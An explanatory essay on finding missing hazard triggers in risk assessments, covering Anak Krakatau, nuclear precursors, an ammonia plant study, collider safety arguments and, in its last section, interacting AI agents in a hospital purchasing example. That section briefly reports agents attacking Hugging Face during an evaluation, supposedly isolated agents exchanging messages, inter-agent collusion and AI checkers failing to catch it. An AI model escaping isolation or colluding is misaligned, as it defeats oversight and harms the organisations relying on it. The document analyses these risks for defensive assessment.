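Scientists had described this trigger years before. A small landslide on the volcano had probably caused a tsunami about 2 m high in 1981. *Tsunami hazard related to a flank collapse of Anak Krakatau Volcano* (Giachetti and colleagues, 2012) modelled a much larger collapse, in which an assumed 0.28 cubic kilometres of the south-western side fell. In the model, the collapse raised a wave 43 m high, and waves of 15 to 30 m reached the neighbouring islands in less than a minute. The waves took about 30 minutes to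 reach the more distant coasts, which the Earth Observatory of Singapore says fits what happened in 2018.

There were also signs at the volcano itself. Walter, Haghshenas Haghighi and colleagues (2019), in *Complex hazard cascade culminating in the Anak Krakatau sector collapse*, used ground and satellite data to show that its activity was elevated before the collapse. A volcanologist told National Geographic that a collapse and tsunami were a known hazard there, but that this did not make the timing or size predictable.

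A warning system could still have helped without predicting the collapse. If it had detected the slide within ten minutes, people on coasts 30 minutes away would have had about 20 minutes to leave the beach. According to the Bandung Institute of Technology's *December 2018 Anak Krakatoa Volcano*, Indonesia's volcano monitoring recorded earthquakes and signs of rising magma, but could not detect a tsunami that occurred without an earthquake. According to TheScienceBreaker's summary of a 2020 study by Ye and colleagues, the US Geological Survey did not detect the collapse. A local network detected it but misidentified the type of event.

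The trigger was therefore known to science but missing from the operating model, the set of events to which the warning system could respond. A trigger unknown to science requires new research, but when one is missing only from the operating model, someone has to read the existing research and work out what each sensor would record if the event happened. Doing this for Anak Krakatau would have shown that no alarm would sound.

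The distinction also helps with the writer Nassim Taleb's objection, mentioned in *Reimagining the History of Extreme Events* (Woo, 2022), that he doubted any algorithm could find "Black Swans", disasters that nobody has recognised as possible. He may be right, but Anak Krakatau was not a Black Swan, and a literature search would have found the hazard.

There is less evidence about what has changed since the disaster. Soon afterwards, the Earth Observatory of Singapore said a new tsunami warning system would be running in 2019. Ye and colleagues proposed real-time monitoring of long-period seismic waves, the slow vibrations that a large landslide produces. *Development of early warning system for tsunamis accompanied by collapse*, published in 2023, deals with this volcano, which suggests that detecting a collapse in time was still partly a research problem. A coastal town that relies on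 the new system should ask whether the system can raise an alarm when there is no earthquake, and whether anyone has tested that.

### The hindsight objection

After a disaster such as Fukushima, near misses such as Blayais look like obvious warnings. A sceptic could object that writers pick the few that fit from hundreds of near misses, most of which lead to nothing. At the time, French officials classified Blayais at level 2 on the international scale of nuclear events, which goes up to 7, according to EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*.

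A fairer test is to take every event that a programme flagged under rules it had set beforehand, and count how many preceded an accident or led to a change. None of the NRC's 74 precursors preceded an accident, because no American reactor suffered core damage in that decade. However, ten years without core damage are almost no help in judging whether the scores are accurate. The two largest scores were at least 1 in 10,000 each and made up about 65% of the total, so all 74 events together had at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing core damage. Even if the true chance were 3%, a hundred times that minimum, there would be a 97% probability of no accident.

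The share that led to a change is harder to find, because Hunter does not count the repairs or new procedures that followed. The nearest figure is that 51% of the decade's precursors came from inspection findings of more than very low safety significance. Such a finding puts pressure on the plant to fix the fault but does not prove that it did. Hunter also names ineffective corrective action programmes as one of the most likely causes of the findings that most affected risk, which means that some plants had a system for dealing with known problems that had not worked. To answer the sceptic, a programme should record what each plant changed and check later whether the change is still in place.

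People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss that ends well. The Carnegie Endowment lists three earlier cases in which a flood or earthquake exceeded what a nuclear plant was designed for: Blayais in 1999, Madras in India in 2004 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan in 2007. All the operating reactors shut down safely. These three outcomes were weak evidence that plants have plenty of margin, though an operator in 2010 could have drawn that conclusion. Even if one in three such events led to core damage, there would be a 30% chance of three safe outcomes in a row.

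A near miss can justify a change even if it doesn't predict an accident. France spent an average of about 6 million euros per site after the Blayais flood. If a severe nuclear accident would cost 100 billion euros, the whole programme would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one, over the remaining life of all the plants, by 0.11 percentage points. Nobody can measure a reduction that small from the accident record, so the justification for the work has to come from what the flood showed about the dykes, trenches and doors.

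## Estimating what the search has missed

Even a thorough search will probably miss some triggers. An assessor can't count the missing triggers directly, but can estimate roughly how many there are and how much they might matter. A good way to start is to compare several teams' assessments of the same plant, because each team may find triggers that the others missed.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

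Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant in a project called ASSURANCE. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues reported the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002). The plant had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents and the same answers to their questions, but each used its own methods.

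All seven teams listed the most important accidents, which is reassuring about the main hazards, but their lists differed substantially in detail. The organisers had no complete list to check against, so the exercise could not have revealed a hazard that all seven teams missed.

The frequencies varied far more. Six teams calculated how often certain accidents would happen, and then repeated the work after agreeing on facts such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries. The table shows how many times higher the highest estimate was than the lowest:

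| Accident | First round | With agreed facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| The ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| The truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the pipe was over the plant itself, as one team had considered 10 m of pipe and others 800 m or more. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that agreeing on the facts reduced the range for nearly every accident to a factor of 10 to 100, but their figures for the ship's arm and the truck's tank are well outside that.

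The highest estimate for the truck's unloading arm came from a team that divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving, a defective flange, and badly connected flanges. Failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses dominated the result. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the range of estimates would fall to a factor of 40. They may be right, but discarding the estimate could also mean discarding causes that only one team had tried to count.

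The teams also disagreed about consequences. If a ship's tank burst, the gas could kill up to 65 m away by one estimate and up to 10 km away by two others, partly because nobody knew how much of the ammonia would dissolve in the water. For the large refrigerated tank, the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole contents escaped at once, and others assumed that the outer concrete wall held.

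The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, so their rankings were more reliable than their numbers. A single team may not realise how uncertain its numbers are. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which each team's margin of error was much smaller than the differences between the teams' estimates.

### Estimating the number of missing hazards

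Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks. An assessor can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of hazards from two lists of them.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the hazards, the total is:

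30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

The two teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards between them, so about 4 remain.

The estimate is sensitive to the number of hazards the two lists share. With 16 hazards in common, the total would be 45 and 7 would be missing. With 20 in common, the total would be 36 and only 2 would be missing. Someone therefore has to decide carefully whether "pump failure" on one list and "loss of cooling flow" on the other are the same hazard.

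The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Shared training breaks both assumptions. Suppose there are really 60 hazards, and both teams' training covers only the same 40. The first team finds 30 of those 40 (75%), and the second finds 24 (60%). If they search independently within the 40, about 18 hazards will appear on both lists. The lists are the same length as before and overlap by the same amount, so the estimate is again 40, but the teams have missed 24 hazards instead of 4.

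In effect, the method estimates how many hazards teams like these could find, so if the teams are similar, the result is best treated as a minimum. If one team specialises in floods and the other in electrical faults, the estimate will be too high because they will find few of the same hazards.

The count also doesn't measure how serious the missing hazards are. Four missing hazards might be four kinds of minor leak, or they might include a tsunami.

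### The chance that the argument is wrong

An assessment can also be wrong because of a mistake in its reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability that matters, an assessor has to include the case where it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

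Here X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe unlikely, and gives that a probability of 1 in 1,000 too. The two parts are:

- The argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion.
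- The argument is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study sampled papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found that about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

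These rates are only a rough guide to safety reports, partly because most rounding errors don't change the conclusion. An assessor who counts such errors as flaws should therefore use a high P(not A) but a low P(X | not A). Combining the 11% with a probability that applies only to serious mistakes would greatly exaggerate the risk.

The formula also works for frequencies, such as the core damage frequency of 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ a year in TEPCO's PSA for Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. Suppose a reader in 2010 saw a 1% chance that the PSA had omitted an important cause, and thought such a cause would damage the core once in 10,000 years. The possible omission would add 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 a year, about 25 times the published figure. The real chance was far higher than 1%, because the PSA did not cover tsunamis.

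### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. Their main example of a faulty model comes from Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954.

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb reportedly predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 6 megatons as the best guess within that range, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (18,000 square km) and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

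The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel. They supposedly counted only on the other form, lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium releases a lot of energy when it fuses.

Ord and colleagues incorrectly describe the missing process as the "decay" of lithium-7, which is stable. Lithium-7 breaks up only when a fast neutron hits it, producing tritium, helium and a slower neutron that can then make more tritium from lithium-6.

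The usual explanation, that lithium-7 made the yield so large, is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that physicists knew little about the lithium-7 reaction at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the reaction's likelihood at less than a sixth of the value Los Alamos reached that July, though the paper covered only part of the reaction. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern programs, it found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. The Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own programs.

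Bates and Chadwick suspect other weaknesses in the original calculations, perhaps in their treatment of materials under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully known. They publish no figures from the new calculations, so outsiders can't easily check them, but agreement between two laboratories is still better evidence than a story writers repeated for decades.

Castle Bravo is still evidence that skilled scientists can be badly wrong when the stakes are high, since the yield was nearly twice the top of their predicted range. But it is no longer a good example of a known omission. Assessors who study accidents can also learn from it that a plausible missing trigger can become the accepted explanation before anyone has calculated whether it was large enough to explain the yield.

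### Thirty steps to a safe collider

In the 1990s some people worried that a new collider at Brookhaven, near New York, could create "strange matter" by smashing particles together at very high energy. This hypothetical substance might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be:

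1 − 0.9999³⁰ = 0.003, or 0.3%.

They say this would easily overshadow the risk estimate. The comparison is a little loose, because an error in the argument would not by itself destroy the Earth. But the chance of error would still add more than 2 in a billion to the risk unless the probability of disaster, given an error, was below about 1 in 1.5 million. A figure that low would be hard to justify without another argument.

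The Brookhaven safety case had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions between particles from space had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to notice if such collisions had destroyed the Earth, so its survival is weak evidence of safety.

The safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, also changed. Johnson, a law professor, describes the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading physicist questioned that theory the next year, so CERN commissioned new work based on observations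 of stars.

The conclusion that the LHC was safe stayed the same while the reasons for it changed. Johnson thinks this could be a sign that the research started from the answer. It could also mean that the conclusion was right and the physicists were finding better reasons for it. Either way, the changes show that the earlier arguments were less secure than they had seemed.

### Three objections

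Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a mistake in a report could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than stated as that it is higher. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, correcting a mistake can lower the figure by one in a billion at most, while it could raise it by far more. Finding a flaw does not always reveal more danger. The corrected limit for colliders was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion a year, though nobody could have known that before doing the work.

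Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply is persuasive for pencils but less helpful for a new technology, where people disagree about which mechanisms are plausible and delay may have risks of its own. The formula doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so an assessor still has to compare the risks of going ahead with those of waiting.

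The most serious objection is that P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is a guess. Ord and colleagues admit it is the hardest part to estimate. They suggest working backward from the risk people would accept. Suppose the limit for a collider is 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%. Physicists can then try to show that it is below that limit.

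It also helps to try several guesses. In the one-in-a-billion example, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 910 million |

The reported figure is roughly right only in the last row. The table does not show which row is correct, so publishing "one in a million" as a new measurement would be a mistake. The table is more useful for deciding whether the safety argument needs another independent check.

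Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate, the weighted average of the two estimates is about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's estimate.

### Reducing what remains

A second argument helps if it would still hold even if the first failed. The 2008 LHC study gave three such arguments. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. Third, if both claims were wrong, black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

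Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If they are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. If 10% of the flaws are shared, both are wrong about once in 925 cases, according to the beta-factor formula. Shared flaws are likely when the same people write and check the arguments. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division. Repeated reviews can also miss the same mistake, as when four engineering reviews failed to notice a simple design error that made one of the LHC's magnets explode during a test in 2007.

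Observations can put an upper limit on a risk without a list of its causes. If a type of plant runs for 3,000 years in total without a certain accident, the frequency is probably below 1 in 1,000 a year, because at that frequency there would be only a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing none. This limit covers triggers that nobody has thought of, as long as future conditions are like past ones. But setting a limit of one in a million a year would take about 3 million plant-years without the accident.

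Ord and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions for small, common events with what happens, which gives an earlier check than waiting for a major accident. If a model predicts one leak in 100 years and the plant has had five in 20, the model is almost certainly missing a cause of leaks, and it may be missing a cause of something worse.

A plant can also have protection that works regardless of the trigger. A watertight switchboard room keeps out water from a wave, a river or a burst pipe in the corridor. This lowers P(X | not A), since the plant may survive even if the hazard list is wrong. If the protection works in nine out of ten unforeseen cases, it cuts the risk from those cases to a tenth. It has its own weaknesses, which an adversarial team could look for. For example, a watertight room can hold in water from a pipe that bursts inside it.

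### How a reviewer can tell that the search stopped too early

The main American guidance on this for nuclear plants is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017). The NRC still listed it as the latest edition in August 2026. It covers cases in which a plant's owner uses a PSA to support a request to the regulator, such as one for permission to change the plant.

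The guidance divides completeness uncertainty into known and unknown omissions. If a known omission could affect the decision, the owner can add it to the PSA, change the request so that the omission no longer matters, or show by a simpler analysis that it is too small to matter. A reviewer will probably reject an application that offers no good reason for leaving something out.

Drouin and colleagues also say that an owner can't drop a hazard merely because the plant meets its design rules or because the operators might be able to recover from it. The owner also can't assume that a hazard that is harmless at full power is harmless when the reactor is shut down.

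The guidance is weaker on unknown omissions, which it leaves to other measures such as safety margins. Even the strictest of the simpler analyses covers only the worst "credible" outcome, meaning one that relevant experts could believe. In 2010, experts would probably not have considered the 2011 earthquake credible.

NRC staff generally do not audit a PSA if its calculated risk is less than about a tenth of the guideline. Leaving out a hazard lowers the calculated risk, so an incomplete PSA may get less scrutiny than a complete one. The NRC's separate check of what the PSA covers would catch an obvious gap, such as a missing tsunami analysis, but probably not a trigger that nobody had thought of.

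A reviewer can therefore look for other signs that the assessors stopped too soon:

- The last search still found serious hazards. If four workshops found 14, 9, 7 and 6 new ones, a fifth would probably find more. If they found 14, 5, 1 and 0, it is more reasonable to stop, or to try a different method.
- Everyone who searched had the same background. A run of workshops that finds nothing new may only mean that this group has run out of ideas.
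- Many hazards appear on only one team's list. In the capture-recapture example this is true of 18 out of 36, and a third team as good as the first would be expected to find three of the remaining four.
- The calculated risk is far lower than the chance of a mistake in the calculation, and there is no second argument to support it.
- The assessors stopped on a date set in advance, and nobody recorded which questions were still open.

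A reviewer should also ask whether more searching would be worth the cost. Suppose another month costs 200,000 euros and has a 5% chance of finding a trigger that would cause a 10-billion-euro accident once in 10,000 years. Removing that trigger would save 30 million euros on average over the plant's remaining 30 years (10 billion × 30/10,000). A 5% chance of finding it is worth about 1.5 million euros, less the expected cost of the repair. The 5% is a guess, but if the repair were cheap, the search would pay for itself at any chance above about 0.7%.

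## Finding triggers between AI systems that interact

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment system. Firms have begun to connect their agents to those of suppliers and customers, so one agent's mistake can trigger another's. An assessor can look for these triggers using much the same methods as in a chemical plant, but many AI assessments start from a single model and include little about its connections to other systems.

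### What current assessments cover

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm, one of which is biology and chemistry. In May, it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For the first three, assessors place a model in a tier according to what it could do or help someone else do. OpenAI has not set tiers for manipulation, and thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests beforehand.

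OpenAI will update its report on a model if connecting it to OpenAI's own systems materially increases the risk. But the framework doesn't require anyone to analyse how the model would interact with other companies' AI systems.

The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Interacting systems may cause harm through many smaller incidents. If a shared fault made 20,000 purchasing agents lose $100,000 each over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but no single loss would come near the threshold. OpenAI doesn't limit its definition to single incidents, but an assessor who applied the $1 billion cutoff to each loss would miss this case.

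The scope may change because OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closer to requiring an analysis of interactions. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models, not the systems that firms build from them, but providers should still take into account other software that may foreseeably incorporate the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also consider a model's tendencies and the access it has, as well as its capabilities. The code's appendix on sources of risk includes collusion, conflict and poor coordination with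 other AI systems.

A provider who ignored interactions altogether would therefore not be following the code. But the code does not specify how to search for them. Providers must write "appropriate" risk scenarios, and they decide how many to write and in how much detail.

The code also leaves out most of the firms that connect agents to each other. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, its chairs said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. A hospital that links its purchasing agent to a supplier's sales agent would not have them, although it knows far more about that link than the model's developer does.

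Most safety tests also examine one agent at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 published tests of agent safety. In nine of them, the danger came from interactions between agents. Thirty-four ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real or imitation tools, and only one used live systems.

The team also ran twelve models on four of the tests and compared how the tests ranked them. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the four tests covered three different kinds of risk, and four tests are too few to settle the question. Still, a good score on one test is weak evidence that a model will be safe in a role the test did not cover.

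### Three lists of multi-agent risks

An assessor who wants a starting list of hazards can choose from several. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) drew up one of the most widely used in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. They divide failures into three kinds according to the agents' goals:

- Miscoordination: the agents want the same thing but get in each other's way.
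- Conflict: the agents want different things.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate against the interests of other people.

The report also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures, such as network effects and differences in what each agent knows. A large group of researchers compiled it from real cases, published research and some small experiments of their own. In one experiment, they trained two AI drivers, each on a different country's road conventions, and had both make way for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed in 77.5% of trials, compared with 5% for models without this training. Each driver was following its own country's rules correctly, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

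*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a survey of existing research and two invented scenarios, one about an electricity grid and the other about social welfare. In the grid scenario, trading agents may make prices swing by all reacting to the same signal, or keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to. The scenarios show only that these outcomes are plausible, because nobody ran the systems.

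The third list comes from the Gradient Institute, which prepared it for the Australian government. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, drew on the research literature and consulted ten people about industry practice. They sort risks by who governs the agents:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | One organisation controls every agent | An internal claims-processing system |
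| Federated | Several organisations share agreed rules | An online marketplace |
| Open | No central authority | Agents that meet on the public internet |

The tiers are useful because an assessor can use them to identify who could fix a problem. Reid and colleagues say they chose risks based on current evidence and did not try to list every risk. They also leave out failures of single agents and cases where people break the agreed rules, so an assessor has to add both.

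Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because Darius and colleagues generalised many of Hammond's risks and the Australian team could draw on the earlier research. An assessor who used the overlap to estimate how many risks are still missing would probably get too low a number.

Rating risks separately also gives little information about how they combine. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as now. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If most of them shared a few causes, that chance could be far lower, but several catastrophes would then be likely to occur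 together. The rated risks include competition between developers, which could easily make many of the others more likely.

### Four systems that buy gloves

Suppose that a hospital uses AI to buy surgical gloves. Four systems take part:

- The purchasing agent watches the stock, negotiates with suppliers and writes the orders.
- The supplier's sales agent sends quotes and invoices.
- The checking model compares each order with the quote, then approves or rejects it.
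- The payment agent pays the invoice for an approved order.

The checking model and the purchasing agent use the same base model, the general-purpose model that a developer adapts for a particular job. Hospital staff look only at orders above €10,000.

The boundary should include all four systems and whatever they share, such as the stock database, the file of quotes and the order history. It should also include the wards that need the gloves, because they would suffer most from a shortage.

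The hospital controls the purchasing agent and the checker, so it can test them, change them or switch them off, but it cannot inspect the sales agent. If both sides trade through a marketplace with common rules, the hospital can at least complain to the operator. Otherwise it should assume that the sales agent may send any message, including a false one.

The assessor should also list the connections that are not supposed to exist. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The next month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that nobody should rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. The company now tests whether agents can communicate with others they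 should be cut off from. An assessor should do the same test before treating two agents as independent.

### Filling in the matrix

The matrix below has four hazards as columns. Two of its rows are ordinary events that are not hazards in themselves.

| Trigger | False quote | Wrong order | Wrong approval | Wrong payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False quote | Plausible: the sales agent copies it into the next quote | Plausible: the purchasing agent uses the wrong pack size | Plausible: the checker compares the order with the false quote | Plausible: the invoice repeats the error |
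| Wrong order | Plausible: the sales agent bases later quotes on it | Plausible: the purchasing agent reuses it as a template | Plausible: it comes with a convincing explanation | Only through a wrong approval |
| Wrong approval | No known route | Plausible: it enters the order history as a good example | Plausible: the checker uses it as a precedent | Plausible: the payment agent pays |
| Wrong payment | No known route | Plausible: an unpaid order looks cancelled, so the purchasing agent repeats it | No known route | Plausible: a second attempt pays twice |
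| Base model update | Only if the sales agent uses the same model | Plausible: old instructions work differently | Plausible: the checker becomes more lenient | Only if the payment agent uses the same model |
| Very long negotiation | Plausible: the sales agent loses track of the terms | Plausible: the purchasing agent loses a limit on quantity | Plausible: the checker receives an incomplete summary | Only through a wrong approval |

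The trigger in the last row can occur without an attacker or a broken part. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text, so during a long task its software may summarise the earlier messages. Li and colleagues warn that the summary can omit a safety instruction, such as one to ask for confirmation before acting.

The simplest chain is at the top of the table. Suppose the hospital needs 20,000 pairs of gloves, and the sales agent quotes 100 pairs a box when each box holds 50. The purchasing agent orders 200 boxes instead of 400. The checker approves the order because it matches the quote, and the payment agent pays. At €8 a box, the order costs €1,600, so no person reviews it, and the wards get half the gloves they need.

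The €10,000 limit screens orders by cost, but the harm comes from the shortage. A wrong order for cheap gloves could do more damage than one for expensive office chairs. The hospital could instead ask staff to review orders for any item the wards cannot do without.

A failed payment can also start a loop. The purchasing agent may treat the order as cancelled and place it again. The checker approves the second order because it also matches the quote, and when the payment system recovers, the hospital pays for both. A test that ended after one purchase would miss this loop.

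### Asking who could give an unsafe instruction

STPA, which looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback, can find problems that the matrix doesn't show. The checker's approval is an instruction to the payment agent. It could be unsafe in four ways:

- Absent: the supplier gets no money and stops its deliveries.
- Wrong: the hospital pays for goods it did not need.
- Too early: the money leaves before anyone has opened a box.
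- Too long: a standing approval continues after the contract has ended.

The assessor then asks why each of these might happen. A wrong approval may come from poor feedback, since everything the checker reads comes from the two agents it is checking. The assessor could require the checker to take the pack size from the signed contract, which neither agent can change.

Drawing the control structure may also show that an instruction is missing. Suppose a nurse notices the half-empty boxes and phones the purchasing office. If the payment agent cannot receive a withdrawal of approval, the office cannot stop the next payment in time. The matrix would not show the missing instruction because no system has failed.

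There is some evidence that STPA works for AI. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three case studies, involving linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative model, and found that the main steps carried over with a few adaptations. Mylius applied it to a published safety case for an AI agent that might try to leak sensitive information, and found causes that an unstructured analysis could miss. Neither study compared STPA with another method on a group of agents belonging to different firms, so STPA's value for the glove purchase is still uncertain.

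### Finding what the safeguards share

A wrong order goes through only if the purchasing agent makes an error, the checker misses it, and no person looks. A false quote causes both the agent's error and the checker's miss, and the low price of the gloves ensures that no person looks. A fault tree would join the three events with an AND gate, which would make the purchase look better protected than it is.

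A shared base model is another common cause. If it tends to read "100 gloves" as "100 pairs", the purchasing agent may make this mistake and the checker may repeat it, even when the quote is correct. Assessors can also compare the two agents' instructions, including who wrote them, and the documents and computing service each agent uses.

Suppose that two checkers each miss 5% of faulty orders. The share that both miss depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones:

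- If their errors are independent: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.
- If the second misses 40% of what the first misses: 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%.

Out of 1,000 faulty orders a year, about 20 rather than two or three would get past both checkers. At that rate, by the beta-factor formula for pumps, shared causes would account for about 38% of each checker's misses, compared with 5% in the pump example.

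### How often AI models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time.

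Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors, which supports the worry about the hospital's checker. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another developer may therefore help less than the hospital expects.

The 60% applies only to questions that both models had already got wrong, and leaderboard questions are very different from quotes for gloves. The hospital therefore can't use it to estimate how many faulty orders its two models would both miss, and needs a figure from its own orders instead.

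To estimate how often the second checker misses an error that the first has missed, the assessor could put 1,000 deliberate errors into test orders. If the first checker misses 50 of them, the assessor gives those 50 to the second. If the second misses 20, the estimate is 40%, with a likely range of about 26% to 54%. That range implies that between 1.3% and 2.7% of all errors would get past both checkers. Fifty cases is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out independence, because the second checker would then be expected to miss only two or three of the 50.

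A less accurate checker may be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another model misses 10% of errors overall but only 15% of those that the first one misses. The pair would miss 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of errors, which is much better than 2%. A short program that compares the pack size with the contract might do better still, because it involves no language model, but it would catch only the errors it was written to look for.

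AI checkers have other weaknesses. Li and colleagues report that AI judges can favour long answers and score their own output 5% to 7% too high. They also cite a 2026 test in which AI judges proved inadequate for detecting collusion between agents. The hospital should not rely on the checker alone to notice if the purchasing agent and the sales agent settle on a price that is good for the supplier.

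### How errors grow between agents

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on how information degrades as AI models pass it on. One model wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. Another then rewrote each article several times in different styles, such as a humorous one, and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite.

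This is a loss of about 6% per rewrite. If the pack size passed through four agents at that rate, it would arrive intact about 78% of the time (0.94⁴). The real loss would probably be much smaller, because the experiment used an older model and asked for changes of style, which make changes of content more likely. Passing the pack size as a number in a fixed field should work better than describing it in a sentence. Each agent could also go back to the original document instead of relying on the last summary.

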